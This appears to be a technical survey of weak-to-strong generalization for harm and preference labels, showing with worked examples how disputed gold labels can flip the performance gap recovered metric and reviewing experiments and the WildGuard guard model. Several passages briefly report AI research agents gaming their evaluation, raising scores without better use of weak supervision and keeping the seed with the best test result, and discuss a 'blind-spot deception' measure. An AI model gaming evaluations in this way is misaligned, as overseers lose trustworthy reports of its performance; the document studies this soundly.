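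A student model has less room to improve on its supervisor when it imitates the supervisor more closely. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the gap between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between student and supervisor. Disagreement doesn't ensure improvement, because the same bound also allows the student to do worse than its supervisor.

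*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes label refinement, a method meant to clean up biased labels before a strong model learns from them. The strong model is given examples labeled by the supervisor and writes new labels, which then serve as training data. In the paper's mathematical framework, a language model's answers are a mixture of several "concepts", such as different personas, and alignment training should change how much weight each concept gets. The supervisor demonstrates the desired mixture imperfectly.

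Somerstep and colleagues found that both refinement and direct training on the supervisor's labels are generally *inconsistent* under these assumptions, meaning that some error relative to the target remains however much data the student gets. Direct training passes on the supervisor's bias. Refinement requires the strong model to infer which concept the examples illustrate, and any weight it leaves on the wrong concepts distorts the new labels. An inconsistent method can still produce a student that beats its supervisor.

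They also describe an idealized alternative that is consistent under further assumptions. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's own answers, works out which ones the supervisor was trying to demonstrate, and uses the strong model's version of them. In a small test, they tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of weaker models. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. A simple version of the alternative transferred the persona without reducing accuracy, though they caution that the method may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

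If the concepts were readings of harm, a strong model could work out from a supervisor's error-ridden labels which reading the supervisor was applying, then apply it more accurately. This works only if the labels fit that reading better than any other. If a supervisor applies a strict reading but misses most sarcastic insults, its labels might fit a lenient reading better, and the strong model would then learn the lenient one. Even when the method succeeds, it recovers the supervisor's reading, whether or not that reading is a good one.

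## How disputed labels change the performance gap recovered

Researchers usually report one PGR per task, computed from one set of gold labels. For harm labels the result also depends on the reading that those labels follow, which the formula can show by naming the reading, R:

PGR(R) = (student under R − supervisor under R) / (ceiling trained on R, under R − supervisor under R)

If the supervisor and student already exist, changing R changes only their scores, but it also changes the ceiling model itself, because that model trains on gold labels.

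Switching to a second reading of what counts as harmful can reverse the sign of PGR, while random errors in the labels have little effect on it.

### Random mistakes in the test labels

Suppose someone flips a share *e* of the yes-or-no test labels at random. A model with accuracy *a* still matches the unflipped labels it matched before, and it now also matches the flipped labels on items it used to get wrong:

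new accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

On average, the flips leave PGR unchanged, because they shrink every model's accuracy by the same factor and then add the same amount, *e*. Subtracting one accuracy from another removes *e*, and dividing one difference by another removes the factor. For example, if a supervisor, student and ceiling model score 60%, 70% and 80%, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers their scores to 58%, 66% and 74% on average. The student then gains 8 of a possible 16 points instead of 10 of 20, and PGR is still 0.5.

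Wrong labels make PGR estimates less precise because they shrink the measured differences between models but not the sampling error. If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, evaluators need roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many items to measure PGR as precisely as they could with correct labels. That is 1.6 times as many when a tenth of the labels are wrong and 2.8 times when a fifth are.

This result assumes that the three models stay fixed and that the label flips are unrelated to the models' errors. If the ceiling model also trains on noisy labels and gets worse, the gap between it and the supervisor narrows and PGR goes up. If tired raters and the supervisor both miss sarcasm, the faulty gold labels match the supervisor's mistakes and PGR comes out too low.

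The cancellation also holds for the measure EleutherAI used, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive item higher than a random negative one. The cancellation generally fails for F1, the usual score for guard models, because F1 also depends on how many texts each model flags.

### The same student under two readings

Suppose a strict and a lenient reading agree on 70% of the texts in a test set. On those texts, the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the student 90% and the ceiling model 95%. On the contested 30%, the supervisor follows the strict reading 40% of the time and the student 70%. A ceiling model trained on either reading follows it on 90% of the contested texts.

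Under strict gold labels the scores are:

- supervisor: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68
- student: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84
- ceiling model: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935

Under lenient gold labels, the supervisor matches 60% of the contested labels and the student matches only 30%. The ceiling model, retrained on lenient labels, still matches 90%.

| | Strict gold labels | Lenient gold labels | Uncontested texts only |
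|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Student | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling model | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.95 |
| PGR | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.67 |

The same student answers score 16 points above the supervisor's under the strict reading and 2 points below them under the lenient one. Someone who saw only the strict result would have no reason to doubt it, since its performance gap recovered, 0.63, is close to the 0.67 on uncontested texts.

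The two sets of gold labels differ on 30% of the texts. Flipping a random 30% of the strict labels instead would leave PGR at 0.63 on average, because random flips shrink the student's and the ceiling model's leads over the supervisor in the same proportion. But the contested texts account for 9 points of the student's 16-point lead under the strict reading. Under the other reading, the student trails by 9 points on those texts and still leads by 7 on the uncontested ones, so it finishes 2 points behind the supervisor.

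These numbers are invented. However, the experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on a similar share of the DICES conversations, and Qwen3Guard's score on some benchmarks depended heavily on its mode.

### Giving both readings equal weight

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between the two readings could score each model under both and average the scores. On a contested yes-or-no text, any answer is right under only one reading, so it earns half a point. In the example, the contested texts then add 0.15 to every model's score, giving the supervisor 0.71, the student 0.78 and either ceiling model 0.815. The added 0.15 cancels when scores are subtracted to compute the PGR, which is 0.67, the same as for uncontested texts alone.

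Averaging the two PGRs gives a different result, 0.26, because each PGR has its own denominator. An evaluator who reports an "average over readings" therefore has to specify which calculation they used.

When two readings are weighted equally, contested texts don't affect the comparison, so a student that flips a coin on each of them scores the same as one that applies a policy consistently. Under any other weighting, they do. Here the student scores higher than its supervisor if the strict reading gets more than about 11% of the weight, and lower if it gets less. With three readings, contested texts matter even under equal weighting, because the average favors whichever answer more readings support.

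### Small gaps and negative gaps

Even when no labels are disputed, a small gap between supervisor and ceiling model makes PGR unstable. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to supervise a 70-billion-parameter one on grade-school math problems. The supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling model 80.36%, so each point of student accuracy changed PGR by 0.18. The student scored 75.2% after ordinary training on the supervisor's answers, a PGR of 0.07, and 81.5% with their improved method, a PGR of 1.2. With 1,319 test problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, or 0.2 in PGR.

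Shi and colleagues also tested models from the DeepSeek series on harder math problems, first on a set of 500 and then on a larger one. One student's PGR was 1.20 on the small set and 0.99 on the large one. It fell because the student went from 1.6 points above the ceiling model to 0.2 below it. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower values on the large set to the supervisor's weaker score there, but that explains almost none of this student's drop, since using the supervisor's small-set score in the formula still gives 0.98. Of the 13 versions they compared, seven had a PGR above 1 on the small set and three on the large one.

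A very low PGR is equally ambiguous. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, report a PGR of −2.25 for a student on everyday moral judgments and −2.43 for another on math problems. The first student scored 12 points below its supervisor and the second only 2.4 points below. The second student's PGR is still slightly lower because the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling model was only one point. Averages over tasks can hide this, since one task with a tiny gap can outweigh all the others. Burns and colleagues used medians for their language tasks, which limits the problem.

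The sign of PGR is also misleading when the supervisor beats the ceiling model. In another of Guo and Yang's tests on moral judgments, the supervisor scored 89.4%, the ceiling model 86.5% and the student 66.9%. The formula gives a PGR of +7.8, even though the student scored more than 22 points below the supervisor, because both the numerator and the denominator are negative. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in such cases and leave the entry blank.

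Disputed labels can create the same situation if evaluators change the reading but keep the old ceiling model. In the two-reading example, the ceiling model trained on strict labels would score 0.695 under lenient ones. The supervisor scores 0.74 and the student 0.72, so PGR would be +0.44 even though the student is worse than its supervisor.

### What the ceiling model learns

A ceiling model learns from gold labels how to recognize texts that are harmful under every reading and how the benchmark labels contested texts. PGR counts both as ability that the student should recover. Under strict labels in the example, the ceiling model scores 25.5 points higher than the supervisor, and 15 of those points come from contested texts.

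Suppose a second student scores 95% on uncontested texts, the same as the ceiling model, but follows the strict reading on only 40% of contested ones, as its supervisor does. It has closed the whole gap on uncontested texts, yet its PGR is only 0.41 under strict labels and 0.54 under lenient ones. To reach 1, it would have to work out the benchmark's policy from a supervisor that doesn't follow it. The ranking of the two students also depends on the reading, with the first ahead under strict labels (0.63 to 0.41) and the second ahead under lenient ones (0.54 to −0.10).

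Gold labels can also influence the student if researchers use them to choose between versions of it. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when the student best matched the gold labels raised PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points over the end of training. They describe this as cheating. Some of the AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues trained models with many random seeds and kept the one with the best test result. On contested texts, this kind of selection favors whichever version happens to agree more often with the benchmark's labels.

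### Scores above 1

A student trained in some other way can beat the ceiling model, which is only the result of one way of training on gold labels. PGR can therefore exceed 1, although *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study, notes that it usually lies between 0 and 1.

Shi and colleagues had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers were consistent enough. They trained the student on those, then had it answer the discarded questions. They added its consistent answers to the training set and trained a fresh copy of the student. On the 500 harder problems this produced a PGR of 1.27, and another round raised it to 1.34. Some of the excess over 1 is probably luck and selection, since much of it disappeared on the larger test. But part of it may be real, because filtered worked answers could be better training material than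 the gold solutions.

With harm labels, the performance gap recovered can also exceed 1 because the student agrees with the labels more often on contested texts. Suppose a student is right on 91% of the uncontested texts in the example and follows the strict reading on every contested one. Its accuracy under strict labels is 0.937, just above the ceiling model's, even though it is worse than that model at recognizing texts that are harmful under both readings.

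### Proposed replacements

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ceiling is too low because the supervisor knows things that the ceiling model doesn't. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% before training. The supervisors scored 4.1 points higher than this, the trained students 7.4 points and the ceiling models 11.2 points. On items that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the trained students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that students learn from their supervisors as well as drawing on what they already knew.

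They therefore propose a higher ceiling that combines the knowledge of both models, 14.1 points above the starting score. Measured against it, the students' average gain is 33% of the gap instead of 46%. The objection to treating the old ceiling as a limit is fair, but the new one is probably too high for yes-or-no tasks. Even a supervisor that guesses at random is right on about half of the ceiling model's mistakes, and those lucky guesses would count as knowledge. Contested texts make this worse, because whenever the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree on one, the combined ceiling is scored as correct whichever label is used.

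Other measures change what the student is compared with. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds the outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = strong baseline's excess error / student's excess error

The strong baseline is the large model trained directly on the limited labeled data, without a weak supervisor in between. A ratio below 1 means that the detour through the supervisor wasn't worth it, which is useful to know when correct labels are scarce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) replaces the supervisor with the untrained model. Its measure, Supervision Gap Recovered, compares training on easy examples with training on hard ones:

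Supervision Gap Recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three scores come from hard test questions, and the performance gap recovered was usually between 70% and 100%. It can exceed 100% because training on easy data can work better than training on hard data when hard examples are more often mislabeled. This is another reason not to treat a model trained on gold labels as an upper limit.

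These measures fix defects of PGR, but each still needs a single answer key. Like PGR, they can give a different result for each reading.

### What a PGR result can establish

The best defense of PGR is that Burns and colleagues used it to test whether a strong model can recover a task from poor supervision, not to settle what counts as harmful. Any clearly defined task is suitable for that test, including applying a harm policy that many people reject. They also developed their methods without using their largest model or about half of the language tasks, which reduces the risk of fitting the methods to particular gold labels.

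Their setup also avoids much of the difficulty over how to read the policy. The supervisor trains on gold labels, so the labels used to train the supervisor and the ceiling model, and to test the student, all follow one reading by design. If that reading is strict and the supervisor follows it on only 40% of contested texts, the supervisor has learned the policy badly, and a student that reaches 70% has recovered some of what the supervisor was supposed to teach.

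The same figures mean something different when the supervisor is an off-the-shelf model, like the chat models Shi and colleagues used. This isn't a problem in math, where the answers aren't in dispute, but an off-the-shelf harm labeler applies its own policy on what counts as harm. A student that moves from 40% to 70% may then be departing from that policy.

PGR is also safer for comparing methods than for judging a single student. If the methods share a supervisor, a ceiling model and a test set, and the ceiling model scores higher than the supervisor, PGR ranks the students in the same order as accuracy does. A small gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model exaggerates the differences between students but doesn't change their order.

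Wen and colleagues' comparison of AI agents with human researchers is one such case, though it uses only one set of preference labels. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the performance gap on math problems and 0.47 on coding. Since those answers can be checked, the method must do more than fit particular raters' preferences.

Suppose a company adopts a strict policy, careful reviewers label the test set by it, and a student gets a PGR of 0.63 with a wide gap between supervisor and ceiling model. The company can conclude that, on texts like these, the student follows the strict policy more accurately than its supervisor does and has closed 63% of the gap between the supervisor and this ceiling model. This result doesn't establish that the student is a better judge of harm in general, or that it would still outperform its supervisor under a lenient policy.

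Counting the contested texts on which student and supervisor differ can sometimes rule out a reversal without labeling the test set again. Changing the gold label of one such text moves the student's lead by two texts, so a student that leads by 160 texts in 1,000 stays ahead if the models differ on fewer than 80 contested texts. In the two-reading example they differ on at least 90, so the count doesn't rule out a reversal.

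## Weak-to-strong experiments on safety, toxicity and preference labels

Researchers running weak-to-strong experiments on harm have used different sources for their gold labels. Some label each prompt according to the dataset it came from, while others use a commercial classifier's score or a rater's choice between two answers. The same lead of a model over its supervisor therefore means something different in each case.

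### Unsafe prompts and toxic text

An early example is *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024). GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium, both tiny by present standards, in telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.181.

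They then trained several supervisors on different random samples of the data and combined their labels by vote. The supervisor's score rose to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, but PGR fell to 0.174. It fell because the supervisor improved by 0.6 points and the student by 0.4. PGR ranks students reliably when they share a supervisor, but voting changes the supervisor. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

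The 6,421 unsafe prompts came from AdvBench and S-Eval, two chatbot safety test sets. These contained too few safe prompts, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write "safe and useful" ones, which brought the safe total to 5,047. The published examples are questions about the role of humor in coping with life's challenges and the importance of the World Bank. The label therefore largely reflects where a prompt came from, and a model could score well by learning to recognize ChatGPT's essay questions. A PGR of 0.181 on such data is weak evidence of how the student would handle borderline prompts.

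One of the published unsafe prompts is debatable. It asks how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos, which some policies would allow. The ceiling model declined to answer. The supervisor produced a sentence thanking its parents, and the student produced one about not needing to thank anyone. The supervisor and student were too weak to respond sensibly, and neither output looks like the result of a more lenient policy.

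The toxicity experiment tested what models write, not how they judge. GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continued sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and Perspective API scored the results. Lower scores are better here. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling model 0.200. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but their own formula gives a higher value:

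(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63

The published figure is the share of the gap that the student did not recover, so the student did better than the paper reports.

The student did better by Perspective's standard, but Perspective was also used to select the training text, which included only passages it scored below 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues criticize this kind of circularity. The scores can also mean little when the text is incoherent. In one sample, the supervisor continued a sentence with "they feel ridiculous the x", which scored 0.505 and counts as toxic under the paper's cutoff of 0.5. The student continued the same sentence with a jumble about New York and a black knight, which scored 0.455 and counts as non-toxic, though few readers would call either continuation toxic.

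Language models can also serve as the standard. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used ChatGPT-4o to compare the harmlessness of models' answers with that of the dataset's chosen answer. On a question about lethal poison, ChatGPT-4o rated only two answers as safer than the chosen one, those from the model trained on gold labels and a student trained with the paper's method. The student's answer gave a detailed warning about the dangers of poison. A judge whose policy favors short refusals might have ranked the answers differently.

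### Equally accurate supervisors with different mistakes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can be wrong on different items. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters in an appendix. They flipped gold labels to create artificial supervisors, each with the same error rate as a real small model. Depending on the supervisor, the errors fell on random items, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the items where the ceiling model was least sure or most confidently right.

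Students trained on these labels often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they soon learned the errors as well when the longest prompts had the wrong labels.

Burns and colleagues ran a more controlled test on science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that saw only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. Students trained this way improved little on their supervisor. When the researchers instead scattered the same number of errors at random, students became far more accurate than their labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of one of these simple supervisors, and the resulting student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

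This last case resembles a supervisor that applies a consistent policy but makes some mistakes. Suppose a supervisor applies a strict policy on insults and mislabels a random tenth of the comments, and that a lenient policy would give the opposite label on 30% of them. The supervisor's accuracy is 90% under the strict policy and 66% under the lenient one. A student that learns the strict policy without the mistakes scores 100% and 70%, so it surpasses its supervisor under both. Its gain under the lenient policy comes entirely from comments on which the two policies agree. On the other 30%, the supervisor matches the lenient label a tenth of the time, by mistake, and the student never does.

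Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's label to every prompt. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The training term that rewards confidence raised PGR to only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 normally.

A simple harm policy might be almost as easy for a large model to copy. None of these tests used harm labels, though, so we don't know how readily student models copy a supervisor's reading of such a policy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people much better than their student models imitated small models.

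### The same student on three harmlessness datasets

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have scored students against individual raters, or against several policies applied to the same texts. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing each student on three datasets with different labeling policies. All three contain pairs of answers and record which is preferable. In Anthropic Harmless, a person chose between the two. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on which answer is safer, and RAIL scores answers on several criteria for responsible AI.

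The researchers trained a supervisor on gold labels from one dataset and had it label more pairs from the same source for a larger student. They then tested both models on all three datasets. The table shows the student's lead over the supervisor in percentage points when Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. Ordinary training uses the supervisor's labels as they are. In SEAM, the large model writes rationales based on principles, and the small model picks the final label.

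| Training method | Training dataset | Lead on Anthropic Harmless | Lead on PKU-SafeRLHF | Lead on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anthropic Harmless | +1.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Ordinary | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Ordinary | RAIL | +1.5 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| SEAM | Anthropic Harmless | −14.7 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | −8.5 | +3.4 | −2.7 |
| SEAM | RAIL | −10.8 | +1.1 | −10.3 |

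Two of the three ordinary Qwen students outscored their supervisors on every dataset, and the three ordinary Llama students in the same experiment never scored below theirs. Counting each dataset as one reading, five of the six students surpassed their supervisors. But several of the leads were under one point, and the standard deviation between training runs was as high as 0.8 points.

Le and colleagues also proposed a method, ANCHOR, that penalizes the student when its internal representations drift far from those it had after pretraining. Students trained with ANCHOR matched or beat their supervisors in all 18 harmlessness comparisons, which is encouraging evidence that a student can improve on its supervisor by more than one standard.

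SEAM's results show the risk of relying on a single test set. Its Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 91.3% on that dataset, compared with 87.97% for the supervisor and 88.05% for the ceiling model. PGR is 42 because the supervisor and ceiling differ by only 0.08 points. But the same student scored 8.5 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless. Whichever dataset supplied the labels, SEAM's Qwen students beat their supervisors on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored below them on the other two datasets. Perhaps the principles in the large model's rationales fit PKU-SafeRLHF's standard for a safer answer better than they fit the other datasets' standards.

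The experiment can't confirm this, because the datasets differ in their texts as well as their policies. For example, prompts average 61 tokens in PKU-SafeRLHF and 149 in Anthropic Harmless, and the answers differ in style. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences.

The choice of dataset also mattered more than the quality of the supervisor. On datasets they had not trained on, including helpfulness data, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below models trained on the test dataset's own gold labels. Training the students on gold labels from their original dataset would still have left a gap of about 5.2 points, so using a weak supervisor's labels accounted for only about 1.2. PGR, as researchers usually report it, measures only this smaller loss.

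Training on a dataset's own gold labels doesn't always produce the best score on that dataset. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test, the Llama ceiling model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%, while the one trained on RAIL scored 96.5%.

### What a PGR of 0.97 recovers

In the highest-profile result on preference labels, Wen and colleagues' AI agents raised PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model supervised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and the test added pairs from two other benchmarks.

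A PGR of 0.97 means that the student predicted the gold preferences almost as well as the ceiling model did. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, ceiling models matched about 79% of the recorded preferences in HelpSteer3 and 73% in Anthropic Harmless. A student that matched the ceiling model's accuracy on Anthropic Harmless could therefore still disagree with the recorded preference on more than a quarter of the pairs. Some of those preferences are presumably rater mistakes, and others reflect tastes that another rater wouldn't share.

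A student recovered nearly the whole gap even though raters disagreed on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2. Perhaps even the ceiling model can't predict the contested pairs well, so they add little to the gap. The supervisor, which had itself trained on recorded preferences, may also have passed on the raters' typical taste. And because the agents received a PGR score for every submission, they may have settled on methods that happened to suit these labels. The reported scores don't show how much each factor contributed. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without making better use of the weak supervision.

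The idea tested on Claude Sonnet 4 had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small setting, but it improved the score on the production model's helpfulness preferences by only 0.5 points, which was not a significant gain. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, although others scored higher in the small setting. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the base model's own preferences clearly enough for the method to correct any labels. This one trial therefore doesn't rule out that other ideas would transfer, but a PGR of 0.97 on two small models is so far weak evidence about large ones.

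### Deciding which weak labels are wrong

The idea that failed to transfer is one of a growing number of methods that try to identify a supervisor's bad labels. It prompts the base model with several phrasings to choose the better of two answers. It then estimates how error-prone the supervisor is on different kinds of pairs, and gives the base model's preference more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. The calculation uses no gold labels, so a label in effect counts as wrong when it conflicts with the base model's preference on the kind of pair where the supervisor seems to err. On contested pairs, this could replace the supervisor's interpretation with the one the base model acquired in pretraining.

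Another of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.75, discards half of the training set and favors examples whose labels fit those of texts that the student model represents similarly. This should remove isolated labeling mistakes but keep most labels that follow a consistent policy, whether or not the policy is good.

A simpler approach is to train only on the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that doing this with a weak model's preference labels gave better results than training on the full set of human annotations. Confident labels may contain fewer accidental errors. They may also leave out most of the contested pairs, in which case the student has to learn how to judge those pairs from some other source. Burns and colleagues, however, found that filtering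 by confidence helped only when weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

Two other methods use gold labels to learn to recognize correct answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's answer is correct. They trained it on one general-knowledge test and used it to filter the supervisor's answers on five others. The supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, was right 52.6% of the time on average. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 87.1% when trained on the filtered labels, 86.0% on the unfiltered labels and 87.0% on gold labels.

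Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead trained the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, its own answer replaces the supervisor's label. Otherwise, the method keeps the supervisor's label but shifts it slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the method raised PGR on science questions from 0.45 to 0.71.

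Both methods suit questions with agreed answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues count a label as correct if it matches the answer key or, in chess puzzles, the best move. Filtering harm labels the same way would require a labeled harm dataset, and the filter would learn that dataset's interpretation of harm. A filter trained on strict labels and one trained on lenient labels could discard different labels from the same supervisor, because each would treat the other's interpretation as an error. Such a filter would still be useful to a company that had already chosen its policy.

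In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained supervisors on human preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's preference data, then trained students on the supervisors' labels. They use "blind-spot deception" to describe cases in which a student confidently prefers the answer that people rejected while its supervisor is close to undecided. These cases made up 0.2% to 46% of the students' errors across eight combinations of dataset and training method.

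Some of these may be dangerous mistakes that the supervisor could not have caught. But a supervisor might also be undecided because the pair is contested, and a confident student might be applying a different interpretation from the rater's. The measure would count the student's answer as deception, even though it is correct under the other interpretation.

Osooli and colleagues found that the best warning sign of confident errors was a wide spread in the student's confidence scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since a student whose scores all stay near the midpoint can't be confidently wrong. Neither the spread nor the count of confident errors can show whether a student misjudges harm or applies a different threshold for harm than the raters do.

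## Guard models said to outperform the language models that labeled their data

Developers of guard models often reverse the usual weak-to-strong setup by training a small guard on labels from a much larger language model. Some then report that the guard outperforms its labeler. One well-documented case is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from the Allen Institute for AI. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the guard surpasses GPT-4, which produced most of its training labels, by up to 3.9% on harmful prompts written to slip past a chatbot's safeguards. Both models are long out of date, but newer claims raise the same questions.

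### Who labeled WildGuard's training data

WildGuard judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. Most of its 86,759 training items are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote harmful and harmless requests, and an automated method disguised some of them with tricks that real users had tried on chatbots. Other language models wrote most of the responses. GPT-4 labeled the results on all three questions, and the researchers recategorized any item whose label differed from the intended one.

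Another 9,491 prompts come from datasets that people had written, but GPT-4 assigned their harm labels. GPT-4 was not the only supervisor. OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate classifier, labeled 1,888 prompts from real chatbot conversations, though these were only about 2% of the items.

Rao and colleagues had people label a sample of 500 items to check GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. A guard that copied GPT-4 exactly would match people equally often, so the most room for improvement was on response harm, but WildGuard's clearest gains were on prompt harm.

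### How the test labels came about

The 3.9% is a difference in F1 points, 85.5 against 81.6, on the disguised prompts in WildGuardTest, a held-out part of the same synthetic data. Three paid raters judged each item, and their majority answer became the gold label. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal.

Harmful and harmless prompts are about equally common in the test set, so a kappa of 0.55 means that two raters disagreed on roughly 22% of the prompts. With three raters, about a third of the prompts would have split the vote. The test has 796 disguised prompts, 341 of them harmful. If disguised prompts divided the raters as often as the others did, more than 250 of their labels depended on a single vote. If both models flagged about 341 of the disguised prompts, WildGuard gave only about 27 more correct answers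 than GPT-4, and changing as few as 14 gold labels could erase that lead.

The researchers removed items on which no two raters agreed, which could happen because raters could also answer "unsure". The final set has 1,777 labels for refusal but 1,756 for prompt harm, so at least 21 prompts apparently lost their harm label. This removed some of the most disputed items, although prompts with a two-to-one vote stayed in.

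Finally, the researchers ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected every item where it disagreed with the gold label. Because the labels were yes-or-no, any correction replaced the raters' answer with GPT-4's. Nobody rechecked the items where GPT-4 and the raters agreed, even though both could be wrong. The paper does not report how many labels changed.

This check can't explain WildGuard's lead over GPT-4. Suppose the raters and WildGuard call a prompt harmful, GPT-4 calls it harmless, and the inspector sides with GPT-4. WildGuard loses a correct answer and GPT-4 gains one. If WildGuard had also called the prompt harmless, both would gain one. The check can therefore shrink WildGuard's lead in correct answers but never widen it. It may still inflate WildGuard's score relative to guards that did not learn from GPT-4, since WildGuard probably agrees with GPT-4 more often than they do.

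Medical statisticians call this kind of check discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using it to estimate a diagnostic test's accuracy. In the agency's example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211. Rechecking only the other 9 patients would not reveal these errors, so the agency recommends also rechecking at least some of the cases where the tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise notes that the practice is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. The FDA also warns against dropping unclear results. One option it suggests is to calculate the scores twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative.

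GPT-4 and the raters also had different instructions. The raters had a list of harm categories, which included misinformation and breaches of privacy. GPT-4 had to judge whether the chatbot should answer the request "according to reasonable AI assistant policies". Rao and colleagues also tried prompts with additional guidelines and kept the version that performed best overall, so they did not deliberately put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. But WildGuard trained on data built around the test's harm categories, while GPT-4 had to infer which requests counted as harmful. Part of WildGuard's lead may come from this closer match to the test's policy.

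### Where WildGuard wins and loses

The table compares the two models' F1 scores, multiplied by 100. XSTest contains mostly harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Task | Test set | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | WildGuardTest, disguised | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| | WildGuardTest, plain | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| | ToxicChat | 70.8 | 68.3 |
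| | OpenAI Moderation | 72.1 | 70.5 |
| | Aegis | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| | SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 100 |
| | HarmBench | 98.9 | 100 |
| Harmful responses | WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 77.3 |
| | HarmBench | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| | SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| | BeaverTails | 84.4 | 86.1 or 83.0 |
| | XSTest | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| Refusals | WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 92.4 |
| | XSTest | 92.8 | 98.1 |

GPT-4 leads most clearly on refusals, where the raters agreed most. On harmful responses, the paper reports two different BeaverTails scores for GPT-4, 83.0 and 86.1. Using the lower score, GPT-4 averages about 82.1 on the four public response benchmarks and trails WildGuard's 82.4, but the higher score raises its average to 82.9 and puts it ahead. The two losses on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench prompts mean little, because every prompt in those sets is harmful and a guard that flagged everything would score 100.

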